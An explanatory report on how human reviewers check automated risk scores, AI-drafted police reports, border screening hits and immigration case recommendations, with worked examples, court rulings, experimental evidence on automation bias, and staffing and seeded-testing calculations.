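The first step serves the same purpose as hiding the similarity score during a face comparison. The officer's own estimate will not be fully independent, since she has just filled in the form and knows which questions it contains, but it gives an inspector something to compare with the software's answer.

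Most systems that require reasons require them only when the officer disagrees, so agreeing is the quickest way to finish. A reason for agreeing can be short, but it has to be about the case, such as "He has threatened her twice this month and knows where she works, but has never used violence." "Consistent with the system's assessment" would not be enough, because an officer could write it without opening the file.

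Suppose the software rates Elena low, and she mentions as she leaves that her former partner has just lost his job and moved into a flat across the street. If the form has no place for the move, the officer should raise the level and say why. Suppose instead that it rates her high because a colleague recorded her former partner as having an old conviction that belongs to another man with the same name. The officer should then correct the form and keep the original version. Officers should lower the level directly only when every answer is accurate but the total is still misleading.

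For a tool like HART, the second officer should instead have to approve any change that makes the outcome worse for the arrested person. In general, one officer could make a change that protects the person with the most to lose, but a change that reduces that person's protection would need a second officer's approval.

### Could officers make a good score worse?

If a formula predicts better than officers do, letting them change its scores could do harm. Experiments on human oversight give some support to this worry. For VioGén, the 2016 study shows that the score has predictive value, and the interviews in Valencia suggest that officers' beliefs about relationships affect how they judge the facts. An officer who overrides the score may be adding the same prejudice a second time.

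However, the formula uses only what is on the form. The Valencia interviewees described women who were too frightened, ashamed or shocked to give a full account when they first spoke to police. Forensic specialists who assess the same women days later sometimes reach a different result. A score based on the first interview can therefore be out of date within a week, though this does not show that the police officer's instinct on the first night is better than the score.

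The 95% figure cannot settle the matter because it measures how often officers changed the score, not whether they were right to. There is even less evidence on HART. Yeung and Harkens note that nobody has systematically evaluated whether it achieved its purpose.

Counting later attacks would not be a fair test, because women whose level an officer raised get more protection, so they may suffer fewer attacks because the officer was right. A better test would have specialists rate the risk in a random sample of files, with the software's and the officer's levels removed, and check whether their ratings were closer to the software's or the officer's. Until someone does this, it seems reasonable to let officers change scores but not to assume their changes are improvements.

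### How a recording becomes a police report

AI drafting tools raise a similar problem, because the officer starts from a text that already looks finished. A well-known example is Draft One, which the US body-camera company Axon launched in 2024. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a narrative. The draft leaves gaps for details the officer must supply, and the officer then edits and signs it.

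Some errors in AI-written reports are obvious. Police in Heber City, Utah, told the television station Fox 13 about a draft that said an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. But an officer might well miss a subtler error and sign a draft that changes "he didn't hit me this time" to "he hit me this time".

A draft made from audio also leaves out anything nobody said aloud. If Elena silently points to a bruise, the transcript won't mention it. Brandner and Louban warn that AI transcription may also mishandle slang or speakers who switch languages. If an officer then used the draft to fill in a risk form, a missed mention of a knife could also lower Elena's score. A reviewer who checked the score against the report would find that they matched.

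Before signing, the officer should play back the recording and check the draft against it for who said what, every "not", and all names, times and quotations. She should add what she saw and remove anything that neither the recording nor her own memory supports. Her reasons for a stop, a search or the use of force need particular care, because the legality of these actions depends on what she knew and believed at the time, and a language model can supply a plausible reason she never had. It is safest to dictate those reasons before she opens the draft.

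### Keeping the first draft

Suppose a report says that a driver smelled of alcohol, but the recording contains no mention of it. The officer may have added this from memory, or the software may have invented it without the officer noticing. The signed report looks the same either way. If the force has kept the first draft, a defence lawyer can find out which it was. Without the draft, an officer questioned in court can blame the software, and nobody can check whether that is true.

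The edit history shows more than the AI draft and the final report alone. It can show that an officer signed a four-page draft after 40 seconds, or deleted a witness's remark that helped the suspect. If an officer's changes make an accurate draft worse, the original draft is evidence of that. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that the AI report-writing tool Draft One was designed not to keep its original drafts.

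Utah and California have passed laws on AI-written police reports. Utah's SB 180 took effect in May 2025 and California's SB 524 in January 2026.

| Question | Utah, SB 180 | California, SB 524 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the report disclose the use of AI? | Yes | Yes, and it must name the program |
| What must the officer confirm? | That they have reviewed the report for accuracy | That they have reviewed it and the facts are true |
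| Must police keep the first draft? | No | Yes, for as long as they keep the report |
| Must police record how the draft was made? | No | Yes, including who used the AI and any footage it drew on |

California's law is much more useful to anyone investigating an error than Utah's, which relies on a disclosure and a promise that an officer can make without playing the recording. But California does not expressly require police to keep every intermediate edit. If an officer generates several drafts and works from the third, the first may be little help in tracing a mistake. Other jurisdictions could require police to keep every generated version and a timed log of changes.

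All this checking takes time, and saving time is the main reason for buying the software. In *No Man's Hand* (2024), Adams and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 85 officers in one US police department. Across 755 reports, AI assistance made no significant difference to how long officers spent writing. Results may differ in other departments, and newer software may be faster. The trial did not test whether the reports were more accurate. A force running its own trial should measure both time and accuracy, and should include the time officers spend listening to the recording, because time saved by skipping that step should not count.

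## Checking automated hits at borders and in immigration cases

The officer who handles Elena's case has met her and can call her back with a question, but someone who reviews a hit at a border usually knows the traveller only from an airline booking or an online form. If the hit matches a record, the reviewer has to find out whether the record is about this person and whether it is correct. A match with a risk rule is harder to check, because a traveller can fit the rule and still have done nothing wrong.

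### From an airline booking to a hit

Airlines that fly into or out of the EU must send the authorities a passenger name record (PNR) for everyone on board. It contains what the airline collected for the booking, such as name, contact details, itinerary, payment method and baggage. Under the EU's PNR Directive of 2016, the airline sends it 24 to 48 hours before departure and again when boarding closes. The data goes to a passenger information unit, an office in each member state that looks for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime.

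The unit's software compares passengers' data with databases and with criteria that officials have set in advance. The databases may only list people or objects that the authorities are seeking or have placed under alert, according to a summary of EU case law by IEU Monitoring. An invented example of the criteria is a one-way ticket, paid for in cash the day before departure, on a route that drug couriers often use. The directive bans using data that reveals a passenger's ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, as European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains.

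An officer in the unit must then review each hit individually, "by non-automated means". This reviewer sees the booking and the record or criteria it matched, but not the passenger. The reviewer can discard the hit or send it to the police, customs or border officers at the airport, who decide whether to question or search the passenger. Those officers may not rely on the automated result alone to make a decision that harms the passenger legally.

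If the reviewer discards a hit, the unit may keep a note of it so that the software does not flag the same person again. Without the note, an innocent passenger who shares a name with a wanted smuggler could trigger a new review on every flight.

### What the Court of Justice requires of reviewers

In July 2017, the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's passenger-data law. *A challenge to systematic and undifferentiated data collection through strategic litigation* describes how Belgium's Constitutional Court then referred ten questions to the EU's Court of Justice. The Court of Justice answered them on 21 June 2022 in Case C-817/19, upholding the EU directive behind the law but interpreting it narrowly. For example, a country may not collect the data for flights within the EU unless it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable,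 according to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022).

**False positives.** The Court relied on a European Commission review of how the directive was working, which reported that human reviewers in 2018 and 2019 found the software wrong about at least five of every six people it identified. Without this check, most hits would lead airport officers to the wrong person. The Court concluded that the system's appropriateness "essentially depends on the proper functioning of the subsequent verification" (quoted in Verfassungsblog, 2023).

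The five-in-six figure depends on how carefully the reviewers worked. A unit that approved every hit without looking would have reported no false positives. The figure also doesn't show how many of the remaining hits concerned people who had committed a crime. The unit would need to hear back from the officers at the airport to find that out.

A reviewer who rejects most hits is less likely to trust the machine too much than a police officer who sees one false alert in 180. The greater danger may be that a reviewer who has just rejected five hits in a row also rejects the sixth, even though it is correct.

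Member states must give reviewers clear and precise rules for checking hits. The rules must contain objective criteria for deciding whether a hit concerns someone who may really be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated processing discriminated. The unit must document the reviews so that others can check them, and the authorities must give the reviewer's conclusion priority over the software's.

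A reviewer can often answer the first question from one file, but rarely the second. Suppose a rule about cash tickets flags a passenger from Ghana. His booking doesn't show whether the rule flags Ghanaians ten times as often as Danes who also pay cash. The reviewer needs regular figures for each rule on whom it flags and how many of its hits reviewers reject. The Court also said that the criteria should take account of facts in the passenger's favour, and a return ticket might be one.

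**Self-learning systems.** The criteria must be "pre-determined". The Court held that this rules out machine learning that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It added that AI's opacity could make it impossible to understand why a program reported a hit, which could deprive the passenger of an effective remedy in court. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* discusses both passages.

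The ruling clearly prohibits a system that adjusts itself. It is less clear about a model that learned from past data and that officials then approved and froze. Freezing the model removes the first objection, but the second still applies if nobody can say why the model flagged a particular passenger. The safest course is to let analysts use machine learning to look for patterns and then have a person write any useful pattern as a rule that a reviewer can read.

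The ruling interprets the PNR Directive, so it does not directly govern other screening systems. However, much of its reasoning comes from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so a traveller refused under another system could make similar arguments.

### Who would review an ETIAS hit

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will screen people who can visit 30 European countries without a visa. It was still not operating in late 2026. The EU had planned to launch it in the last quarter of the year, but in August postponed it indefinitely (Euronews, *Europe has officially delayed the roll-out of the ETIAS travel permit indefinitely*, 2026). The European Commission told Which? that it had not set a new date (*European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*).

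More recent reports suggest that ETIAS will launch in 2027. According to Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe*, the Polish government approved the bill it needs for ETIAS on 10 November 2026 and reportedly expects a launch between April and June, though the official ETIAS website gave no date. UNIAN's *ЄС досі не визначився з датою запуску системи платного в'їзду ETIAS* (2026) notes that applying will be voluntary for at least the first six months. Because ETIAS has not launched, there is no record yet of how well people review its hits, only the procedure in the 2018 regulation that created the system.

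The AI Act gives AI in large EU databases until the end of 2030 to comply, but any AI in ETIAS will miss this extension if ETIAS is not in service before 2 August 2027.

Applicants will fill in an online form about their identity, passport, home, education, occupation and first destination. The software will compare the answers with EU, Europol and Interpol records, a watchlist, and screening rules that combine characteristics such as age range, sex, nationality, place of residence and occupation. If there is no hit, the system issues the authorisation automatically. If there is one, the application goes through some or all of these stages:

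| Stage | Who acts | Time limit | What the applicant learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the match | ETIAS Central Unit, at the EU border agency Frontex | 12 hours from the application | Usually nothing, unless the unit clears the hit and the authorisation arrives |
| Assessing the risk | ETIAS National Unit of the country responsible | 96 hours from the application | The decision, or a request for more information |
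| Supplying information | The applicant | 10 days to reply; the National Unit then has 96 hours | What the unit wants to know |
| Interview, in exceptional cases | The National Unit or a consulate | A decision within 48 hours of the interview | The time and place, and later the decision |
| Refusal | The National Unit | Within the limits above | The legal ground, which country decided, and how to appeal |

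The reviewer in the Central Unit sees the application and the data that caused the hit, and can remove the hit if they do not match. This should clear many cases of mistaken identity. It will do little to help someone flagged by a screening rule, because the applicant does have the age, nationality and occupation that the rule describes.

The National Unit can issue or refuse the authorisation. If an applicant matches a screening rule, the regulation requires the unit to assess the case individually and forbids automatic refusal. But the unit must refuse if the applicant's passport is recorded as stolen or if there is an EU alert refusing the person entry. In those cases the reviewer decides little beyond whether the record concerns this applicant and is still valid, so any mistake in the record carries over into the decision.

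### The UK tool that recommends immigration cases

Software used in immigration casework can affect people long after they have crossed a border. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which cases immigration enforcement staff should act on, and how. It began as a pilot in 2016. PublicTechnology's *Home Office signs £8.5m deal to expand use of immigration casework prioritisation* (2023) covers a later contract to extend it.

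Most of what outsiders know about IPIC comes from training manuals that campaigners and lawyers obtained through freedom of information requests. *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a complaint by the London group Privacy International, describes the manuals in detail. IPIC applies fixed rules and does not learn from data. It makes recommendations on matters such as preparing people for removal from the UK, tracing them, and cutting off their access to benefits and services.

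A caseworker preparing removals sees tabs on the person's details, documents, reporting status, family, vulnerability, barriers to removal, and "harm". The manual also tells the caseworker to check the Home Office's main case databases. Privacy International says the manual does not explain what to look for there or how to weigh one fact against another.

The caseworker can accept the recommendation, reject it or put it on hold. Accepting it requires no explanation. To reject it, the caseworker has to choose a reason from a menu and then update other Home Office systems so that IPIC does not recommend the same person again. For removals, the caseworker has 20 days to reverse a rejection but only five to reverse an acceptance.

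Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* argues that this design pushes staff towards accepting recommendations, because accepting takes less work than rejecting. The time limits also favour acceptance. After a week, a caseworker who mistakenly accepted a removal recommendation can no longer change her answer in IPIC, but a colleague who rejected one has almost two more weeks to accept it.

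The Home Office's reply appears in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), which settled a dispute over how much of the manuals the department had to publish. The department said that IPIC only makes recommendations. It said it encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. It also said that accepting a recommendation has no effect until someone enters the action in the main casework system.

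That last point is the department's best answer, since entering the action gives staff another chance to notice a mistake. But this only helps if they look at the case again instead of copying the accepted recommendation. The manuals also give a sensible purpose for asking staff why they reject recommendations, which is to find faults in the rules and data. The Home Office would find more of these faults if staff also gave a short reason for agreeing, as in the procedure for Elena's risk score. For example, an acceptance that cites a barrier the person overcame years ago would reveal an out-of-date record.

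The Home Office's evaluation found that staff accepted more recommendations than under the previous way of working. Privacy International treats this as a sign of rubber-stamping, but the recommendations may have been better. A blind recheck of a sample of cases, like the one proposed for VioGén, could show which explanation is right. The evaluation also found that staff too often chose "not listed" as their reason for rejecting a recommendation, so the explanations the department did collect were often uninformative.

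The department also says that IPIC only helps decide which case a caseworker should take up next. That can still determine whether a person faces enforcement this month or next year. Managers can narrow the pool of cases with filters, and Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* (2025) says that these include nationality. A caseworker can reject a recommendation but cannot tell from it whether people of other nationalities with similar histories were left out, so someone has to check the filters separately.

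In the freedom of information case, the ICO accepted that IPIC was not an automated decision-making tool and let the Home Office keep the remaining passages secret. Its notice did not decide whether IPIC complies with data protection law. Privacy International asked the ICO to decide that question in an August 2025 complaint, which could lead to a ban, Computer Weekly reported.

### When the screen leaves out an answer

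A reviewer who is free to disagree with the software may still be unable to choose the right outcome because the software does not offer it. For example, from November 2022 the Home Office used its Electronic Monitoring Review Tool in regular reviews of people on immigration bail who had to wear GPS ankle tags. The tool could recommend keeping the tag or replacing it with a handheld tracker that requires the person to scan a fingerprint several times a day, but it could not recommend ending the tracking.

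According to Privacy International, the training material told caseworkers to consider whether any tracking was proportionate, but the form had no standard text for removing it. A second official checked the decisions and could send a case back for amendment if the caseworker had decided to replace a tag with the handheld device. If the caseworker had decided to keep the tag, the official only sent feedback, so the check could not correct a decision that was too harsh.

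The Home Office carried out 1,768 tag reviews between 22 May and 14 August 2023, when it said it was using the tool in all cases. It says it stopped using the tool that August because there was too little evidence that it saved effort. Privacy International disputes that it stopped, citing a May 2024 letter that still referred to an automated recommendation in one person's case.

In the US, ICE uses its Risk Classification Assessment to help decide whether to detain someone during their immigration case. An officer enters facts such as criminal record, immigration history, family ties and vulnerabilities, and the software rates the person's danger to the public and risk of absconding. When ICE introduced the tool nationally in 2013, the software could recommend detention or release, or leave the choice to a supervisor. Officers could disagree with the recommendation, and a supervisor made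 the final decision.

Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had changed its software in 2017 so that it no longer recommended release, even for people it rated low risk, to fit the Trump administration's enforcement policy. Supervisors could still release people. Figures obtained by the New York Civil Liberties Union show that ICE's New York office released about 47% of the people the tool rated low risk until June 2017, and about 3% over the next two years or so.

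The software change cannot explain the whole fall, because the administration had also told ICE to detain more people, and supervisors might have followed that policy regardless of the tool's recommendation. But the change removed a record that would have been awkward for the agency. Under the old version, the file showed a disagreement each time ICE detained a low-risk person whom the tool would have released. In 2020, a federal judge provisionally ordered the New York office to stop refusing release as a blanket policy and to consider people individually.

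A law on such tools should therefore require the screen to offer every lawful outcome, including the mildest. It should also require the authority to tell its supervisory body before removing any of them.

### Why review at the border is harder

The EU's new Entry/Exit System, which registers travellers' faces and fingerprints in place of passport stamps, became fully operational in April 2026. UNIAN reports that it caused such long queues over the summer that countries could temporarily stop taking fingerprints at their busiest crossings. In a survey by the UK travel association ABTA, 13% of visitors who had been through full checks waited about an hour, according to UA.News' *ABTA urges Britons not to apply for ETIAS before system launches*.

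An officer with several hundred people waiting cannot spend 20 minutes finding out whether an old record is wrong. Screening before travel allows more time for this, since a passenger information unit has hours and an ETIAS unit has days. The authority should do the difficult checking then and send the officer at the desk a clear question, such as whether the traveller has ever held a passport with a particular number.

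Someone refused an ETIAS authorisation can appeal, but only in the country that refused it and under that country's law. A tourist refused authorisation for a week in Rome is unlikely to hire an Italian lawyer, and the holiday will be over before any court decides. People already in a country may not find it easier to appeal. In the UK, an estimated 57% of asylum seekers had no legal aid lawyer in late 2024, according to research cited by Privacy International, and people whom the IPIC tool selects are not told that it played a part.

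An authority can also use appeals to find its mistakes. But if hardly anyone appeals, a low number of successful appeals is weak evidence that its decisions are accurate, so the authority also needs to recheck a sample of refusals.

Officials can write the same Arabic, Korean or Ukrainian name several ways in the Latin alphabet, which leads to both false and missed matches. Travellers may also misunderstand a question on a form or a request for documents. Under ETIAS, failing to answer such a request in time is a ground for refusal. Before treating silence as suspicious, a reviewer should check that the request arrived and that the applicant could read it.

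**Secrecy.** The Home Office argued, and the ICO accepted, that people who knew how IPIC ranks cases could get their own treated as low priority. Privacy International replied that knowing what the tool recommends is not enough to manipulate it, because a person would also need to know the weights and be able to change the relevant facts. Both are partly right, because people cannot change their nationality or age but could avoid a payment method if they knew it triggered a rule.

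In the passenger-data case, the Court of Justice ruled that a passenger need not see the criteria while the authorities are dealing with the hit, but must be able to understand how the criteria work well enough to decide whether to go to court. In court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and the evidence, and so must the passenger unless state security is at stake. Authorities could share much of this information earlier without revealing the criteria. For example, a reviewer can write "our records show that you stayed in Spain beyond your 90 days" and let the traveller answer, without explaining how the software found the record.

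### One hit, from match to decision

Suppose that ETIAS is running and Kim Ji-yeon, a 27-year-old from Busan, applies at 09:00 on a Monday to visit Spain. Under "occupation" she selects "unemployed". The software reports three hits. Her name resembles that of a woman barred from the EU. The Entry/Exit System has a record of her arriving in Madrid in July 2026 but none of her leaving. She also fits a screening rule about young, unemployed applicants from her region.

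The Central Unit has until 21:00 to check the matches. It compares the dates and places of birth, sees that the barred woman is someone else, and removes the first hit. The other two correspond to Ji-yeon's data, so they go to Spain's National Unit, which has until 09:00 on Friday to decide or ask her for more information. Before refusing, the reviewer there should answer six questions:

1. **Is the record about her?** The passport number and photograph in the Entry/Exit System are hers, so this hit is not a case of mistaken identity.
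2. **Is the record correct?** It has no exit, which could mean that she overstayed. It could also mean that she flew home on a day when officers had suspended the system because of queues. The reviewer cannot tell which from the screen.
3. **How much does the screening rule show?** Say that 4 in 100 people who fit this rule overstay, compared with 1 in 100 other applicants. The rule has found a group with four times the usual risk, but 96 of every 100 people in the group will go home on time. Refusing them all would turn away 24 people who would obey the law for each one who would not.
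4. **What points in her favour?** She may have a job to return to, earlier trips that ended on time, or family at home. The software looked for none of these.
5. **Has she had a fair chance to answer?** The reviewer should ask when she left Spain and what evidence she has, in simple words and in a language she reads. "Provide documents regarding your previous stay" would invite the wrong papers.
6. **Would the reasons stand up without the hit?** The reviewer should write the reason for refusal without mentioning the software. If nothing remains except "she fits the profile", there is no individual assessment and the unit may not refuse.

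On Thursday the reviewer asks Ji-yeon about the missing exit, and she has ten days to reply. She sends a boarding pass for a flight to Seoul in August 2026, a Korean entry stamp from the next day, and a letter from an employer she will join after her holiday. The reviewer checks that the name and dates match and issues the authorisation.

If she had replied that she stayed until December because she liked Madrid, the reviewer could have refused her because of her own conduct, and she could have challenged that reason. If she had not replied, the law would have allowed a refusal, but the reviewer should first have sent a reminder and checked that the email had not bounced.

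The unit also needs to have the missing exit corrected in the Entry/Exit System. Otherwise the same hit will appear when she next applies, and a busier reviewer may refuse her.

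## Giving reviewers enough time and testing whether they catch errors

The reviewer who cleared Ji-yeon had time to ask her a question and read the answer. With three times as many files, the same reviewer might have refused her. An authority that relies on human review has to know how long a proper check takes, whether it employs enough people to do it, and whether those people catch mistakes.

### Evidence that requiring a human is not enough

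Laws that require human review mostly assume that people can do it well. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world and found little evidence for that assumption. Some policies restrict only decisions a machine makes alone, which leaves the loophole described earlier. Others rely on the person's freedom to overrule the machine, but people often overrule it in the wrong cases. US judges, for example, frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants and detained them. The most demanding policies call for "meaningful" oversight and expect explanations of the machine's output to help, but in several experiments, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

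Green also argues that a human check can do harm by making a bad tool look safe. Officials adopt the tool because they expect someone to catch its errors, and when nobody does, the frontline worker gets the blame. The evidence is mixed, since child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's mistakes. Green concludes that an agency should have to show that its own form of oversight works before it adopts a tool.

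The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether reviewers prevent discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each participant chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. One group had no AI. A second group received recommendations from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

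Despite the warning, participants with the biased AI followed its advice as often as those with the fair AI did, and the biased advice shifted their choices against women and Italians. Participants also rejected much of the good advice. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI.

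The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That seems right, but its experiment involved payments of a few euros and applicants presented as rows in a table, so it cannot show how well an officer would spot an incorrect face match. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been correct, both of which a police force could give its reviewers.

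### When reviewers do better

Many of the worse results come from people with little reason to care whether their answers are right. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field. Studies that did find the bias in such experts had much weaker evidence of it than studies of online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly.

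This is only limited reassurance for police and border authorities. The passport officers described earlier did no better than untrained people at comparing faces, even though it was their job. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, and experienced radiologists were also affected.

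*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public. The cadets followed incorrect AI advice 3.9% of the time, against 9.0% for the public, but they were no more willing to accept correct advice. The cadets' lower rate may be due to their training, or to how the academy selects them. The experiment did not test whether people noticed something the AI had failed to mention.

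*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that a subset of judges outperformed algorithmic recommendations, apparently by using information the algorithm lacked. It also cites a review that rated more than half of the studies it covered at serious risk of bias, so the finding needs some caution.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) describes a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination lost accuracy where the AI was better than the person and gained where it was not. Once the machine is better at comparing faces, a reviewer who only repeats its comparison may therefore add little or make the result less accurate. A reviewer can add a great deal by finding out where the man was that night.

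### How many reviewers a task needs

The basic calculation is simple:

**Reviewers needed = cases per month × minutes per case ÷ working minutes per reviewer per month**

UK police run about 25,000 searches a month on the national database. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each, the reviews take about 4,170 hours a month. A full-time reviewer might have 140 hours a month left after leave, training and meetings, so the work needs about 30 people. If two people must check every search separately, it needs about 60.

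The ten minutes and 140 hours are assumptions, and ten minutes is not much time. When a search returns ten candidates, the reviewer has one minute per face and no time to check anyone's whereabouts. The 30 reviewers have only 33 spare hours a month between them, and one person's week of sick leave uses up nearly all of that.

If demand doubles to 50,000 searches a month and nobody hires more staff, the 30 reviewers can still check only 25,200 at ten minutes each, leaving 24,800 unchecked every month. After three months, 74,400 searches would be waiting, which is almost three months' work even if police run no new ones. In practice, managers would probably not let that happen. Reviewers would keep the queue short by spending five minutes on each search instead of ten, and the monthly figures would show this as a doubling of productivity.

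It is uncertain how much harm rushing reviewers would do. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted pathology, time pressure did not make people follow wrong advice more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors more severe. Few such errors occurred, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect on their frequency.

Authorities should therefore measure how many minutes reviewers need per case before deciding how many staff to assign. They can give reviewers cases with known answers, vary the time allowed, and see when more time no longer helps them catch more errors. A national law or force policy could then limit searches to the number staff can check at the tested pace.

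An office can base staffing on the monthly average number of hits when it reviews stored images, which can wait until the next day. An airport needs enough reviewers for its busiest hour. If 60 hits arrive between 7 and 8 a.m. and each takes five minutes to review, the office needs five reviewers for that hour, even if there is no work for them by 10.

### Sorting cases by what happens next

Reviewers can save time by checking cases more quickly when a mistake would be easy to undo. The table's split of the 25,000 searches is invented but plausible.

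| What police want to do next | Searches a month | Check | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for more evidence in police records | 21,000 | One reviewer, 3 minutes | 1,050 |
| Question the person as a suspect | 3,000 | Two reviewers, 10 minutes each | 1,000 |
| Arrest or detain the person | 1,000 | Two reviewers, 20 minutes each | 667 |

This takes about 2,720 hours, which requires 20 reviewers instead of 30, and gives the most serious cases four times as much attention as before. A team of 30 could handle a rise in demand of about 50%, but not a doubling. At a border, a quick check could be enough before asking extra questions, but every refusal would need a full review.

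Whether a step counts as reversible should depend on how it affects the person concerned. Police can close a records search on a man without him ever knowing about it, but they cannot undo asking his neighbours whether he is a burglar. A traveller whom officers clear after an hour may already have missed her flight.

Sorting by similarity score would be a mistake, because an innocent lookalike also gets a high score. A quick check can also be mistaken later for an identification. For example, a detective might use a three-minute check to justify looking through old files, find nothing conclusive, and a month later read in her own notes that the man was "identified by facial recognition". The software should label the result as unconfirmed and block arrest requests until two reviewers have completed the full check.

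Someone should also recheck a sample of the quick cases. A 2% sample of 21,000 is 420 cases, which at ten minutes each would take 70 hours, or half of one reviewer's month. If 1% of the quick checks were wrong, the sample would contain about four of the 210 errors. That is enough to reveal a problem, but it does not directly help the other 206 people. The EDPS raises the same objection to sampling and recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

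Raising the threshold also saves time, because it produces fewer alerts. For example, a live system might give 400 alerts a month, 300 correct and 100 false. At a higher threshold, it might give 270 correct alerts and 20 false ones. If each alert takes five minutes to review, reviewers save about nine hours a month and handle 80 fewer false alerts, but the system misses 30 people on the watchlist whom it would have flagged at the lower threshold.

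That trade-off might be good if all 30 people are wanted for shoplifting, but it would be terrible if one of them is a missing child. Where the software allows it, police could keep a lower threshold for the child. A manager who is short of staff has a reason to set the threshold too high, because the rota shows the hours saved but nobody records the people missed. The authorising officer should choose the threshold instead, and record how many people it is expected to miss.

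### Why a low override rate proves nothing alone

Reviewers override a tool when they reject or change what it produced. A low override rate may only mean that the tool is usually right, so it doesn't prove that reviewers are approving results without checking them. At the false alert rate that London police reported for 2025, a perfect reviewer would have overridden fewer than 1% of live alerts.

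The rate also hides which outputs the reviewer rejected. Suppose three reviewers each check 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs rejected, out of 50 | Correct outputs rejected, out of 950 | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aisha | 45 | 5 | 5% |
| Ben | 2 | 48 | 5% |
| Carla | 50 | 150 | 20% |

Aisha and Ben have the same override rate, but Aisha catches 90% of the errors and Ben catches 4%. Carla catches every error but also rejects nearly one in six correct outputs. Whether Carla or Aisha is the better reviewer depends on how much harm a missed error does. Carla may be the better choice if a missed error means someone spends a night in a cell.

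An authority should therefore publish how often reviewers override the tool when it is wrong and, separately, how often they override it when it is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* separates its results this way, but the 95% agreement figure for VioGén, which the EDPS repeats, doesn't distinguish cases where the tool was right from cases where it was wrong.

Setting a target for overrides would make things worse, since a reviewer can meet it by rejecting cases at random. Some official guidance treats very frequent agreement with a tool as a sign that the process is effectively automated. That is a fair reason to investigate, but Green points out that if a tool needs constant correction, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

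Publishing two rates is difficult because police often never learn whether the tool was right. To measure reviewers properly, the authority needs some cases where it already knows the correct answer.

### Seeded tests

Airports test whether screeners notice threats by using Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS describes. It inserts pictures of fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments, then immediately tells the screener whether they caught the threat. A seeded test checks other reviewers in the same way, by placing a case with a known answer among the real ones. In a face search, the software could present two similar-looking people as a match.

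Legal compliance checks can easily leave out whether reviewers catch errors. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act's requirements into practical checks. Its controls for human oversight include a manual override, supervision and an audit trail, but no test of whether the overseer notices errors, so a force could satisfy every item even if its reviewers caught none.

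The seeded test cases must include correct matches as well as wrong ones, or a reviewer could get full marks by rejecting every case. They also have to be hard enough, and good wrong matches could come from solved cases in which the software gave an innocent person a high score. The test cases should cover the groups for whom the tool makes the most false matches, because a reviewer may do well overall but badly on those faces.

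If reviewers catch all 100 seeded errors, the test rules out a miss rate much above 3%, at 95% confidence, but a rate of 2% or 3% remains quite possible. Reviewers who miss 3% of errors would still have a chance of just under 5% of catching all 100 (0.97 to the power of 100). When reviewers miss nothing, the upper limit on their miss rate is roughly three divided by the number of seeded errors. A test with 50 errors therefore leaves room for a miss rate of about 6%, and it takes 300 to bring that down to 1%. If reviewers miss five out of 100, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

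If each of 30 reviewers got ten seeded errors a month, the team would complete 300 tests. These would take 50 hours, a little over 1% of the workload, and adding an equal number of correct matches would double the time. But ten tests provide little information about any one reviewer. Someone who misses one error in ten has a 35% chance of missing none in a month. Over a year, that reviewer would get 120 tests and almost certainly miss several.

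These calculations are valid only if seeded errors are like real ones and reviewers cannot tell which errors are seeded. If every seeded photograph comes from the same set of old custody pictures, reviewers will soon learn to spot the test.

In a non-binding guide to the AI Act, Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), proposes a "forced error" mode to test whether reviewers catch mistakes. It would allow this only in test environments, because a deliberate error in a working system could cause a real one. Airport screening does put fictional threats into real work, with good reason, because people may try harder when they know they are practising.

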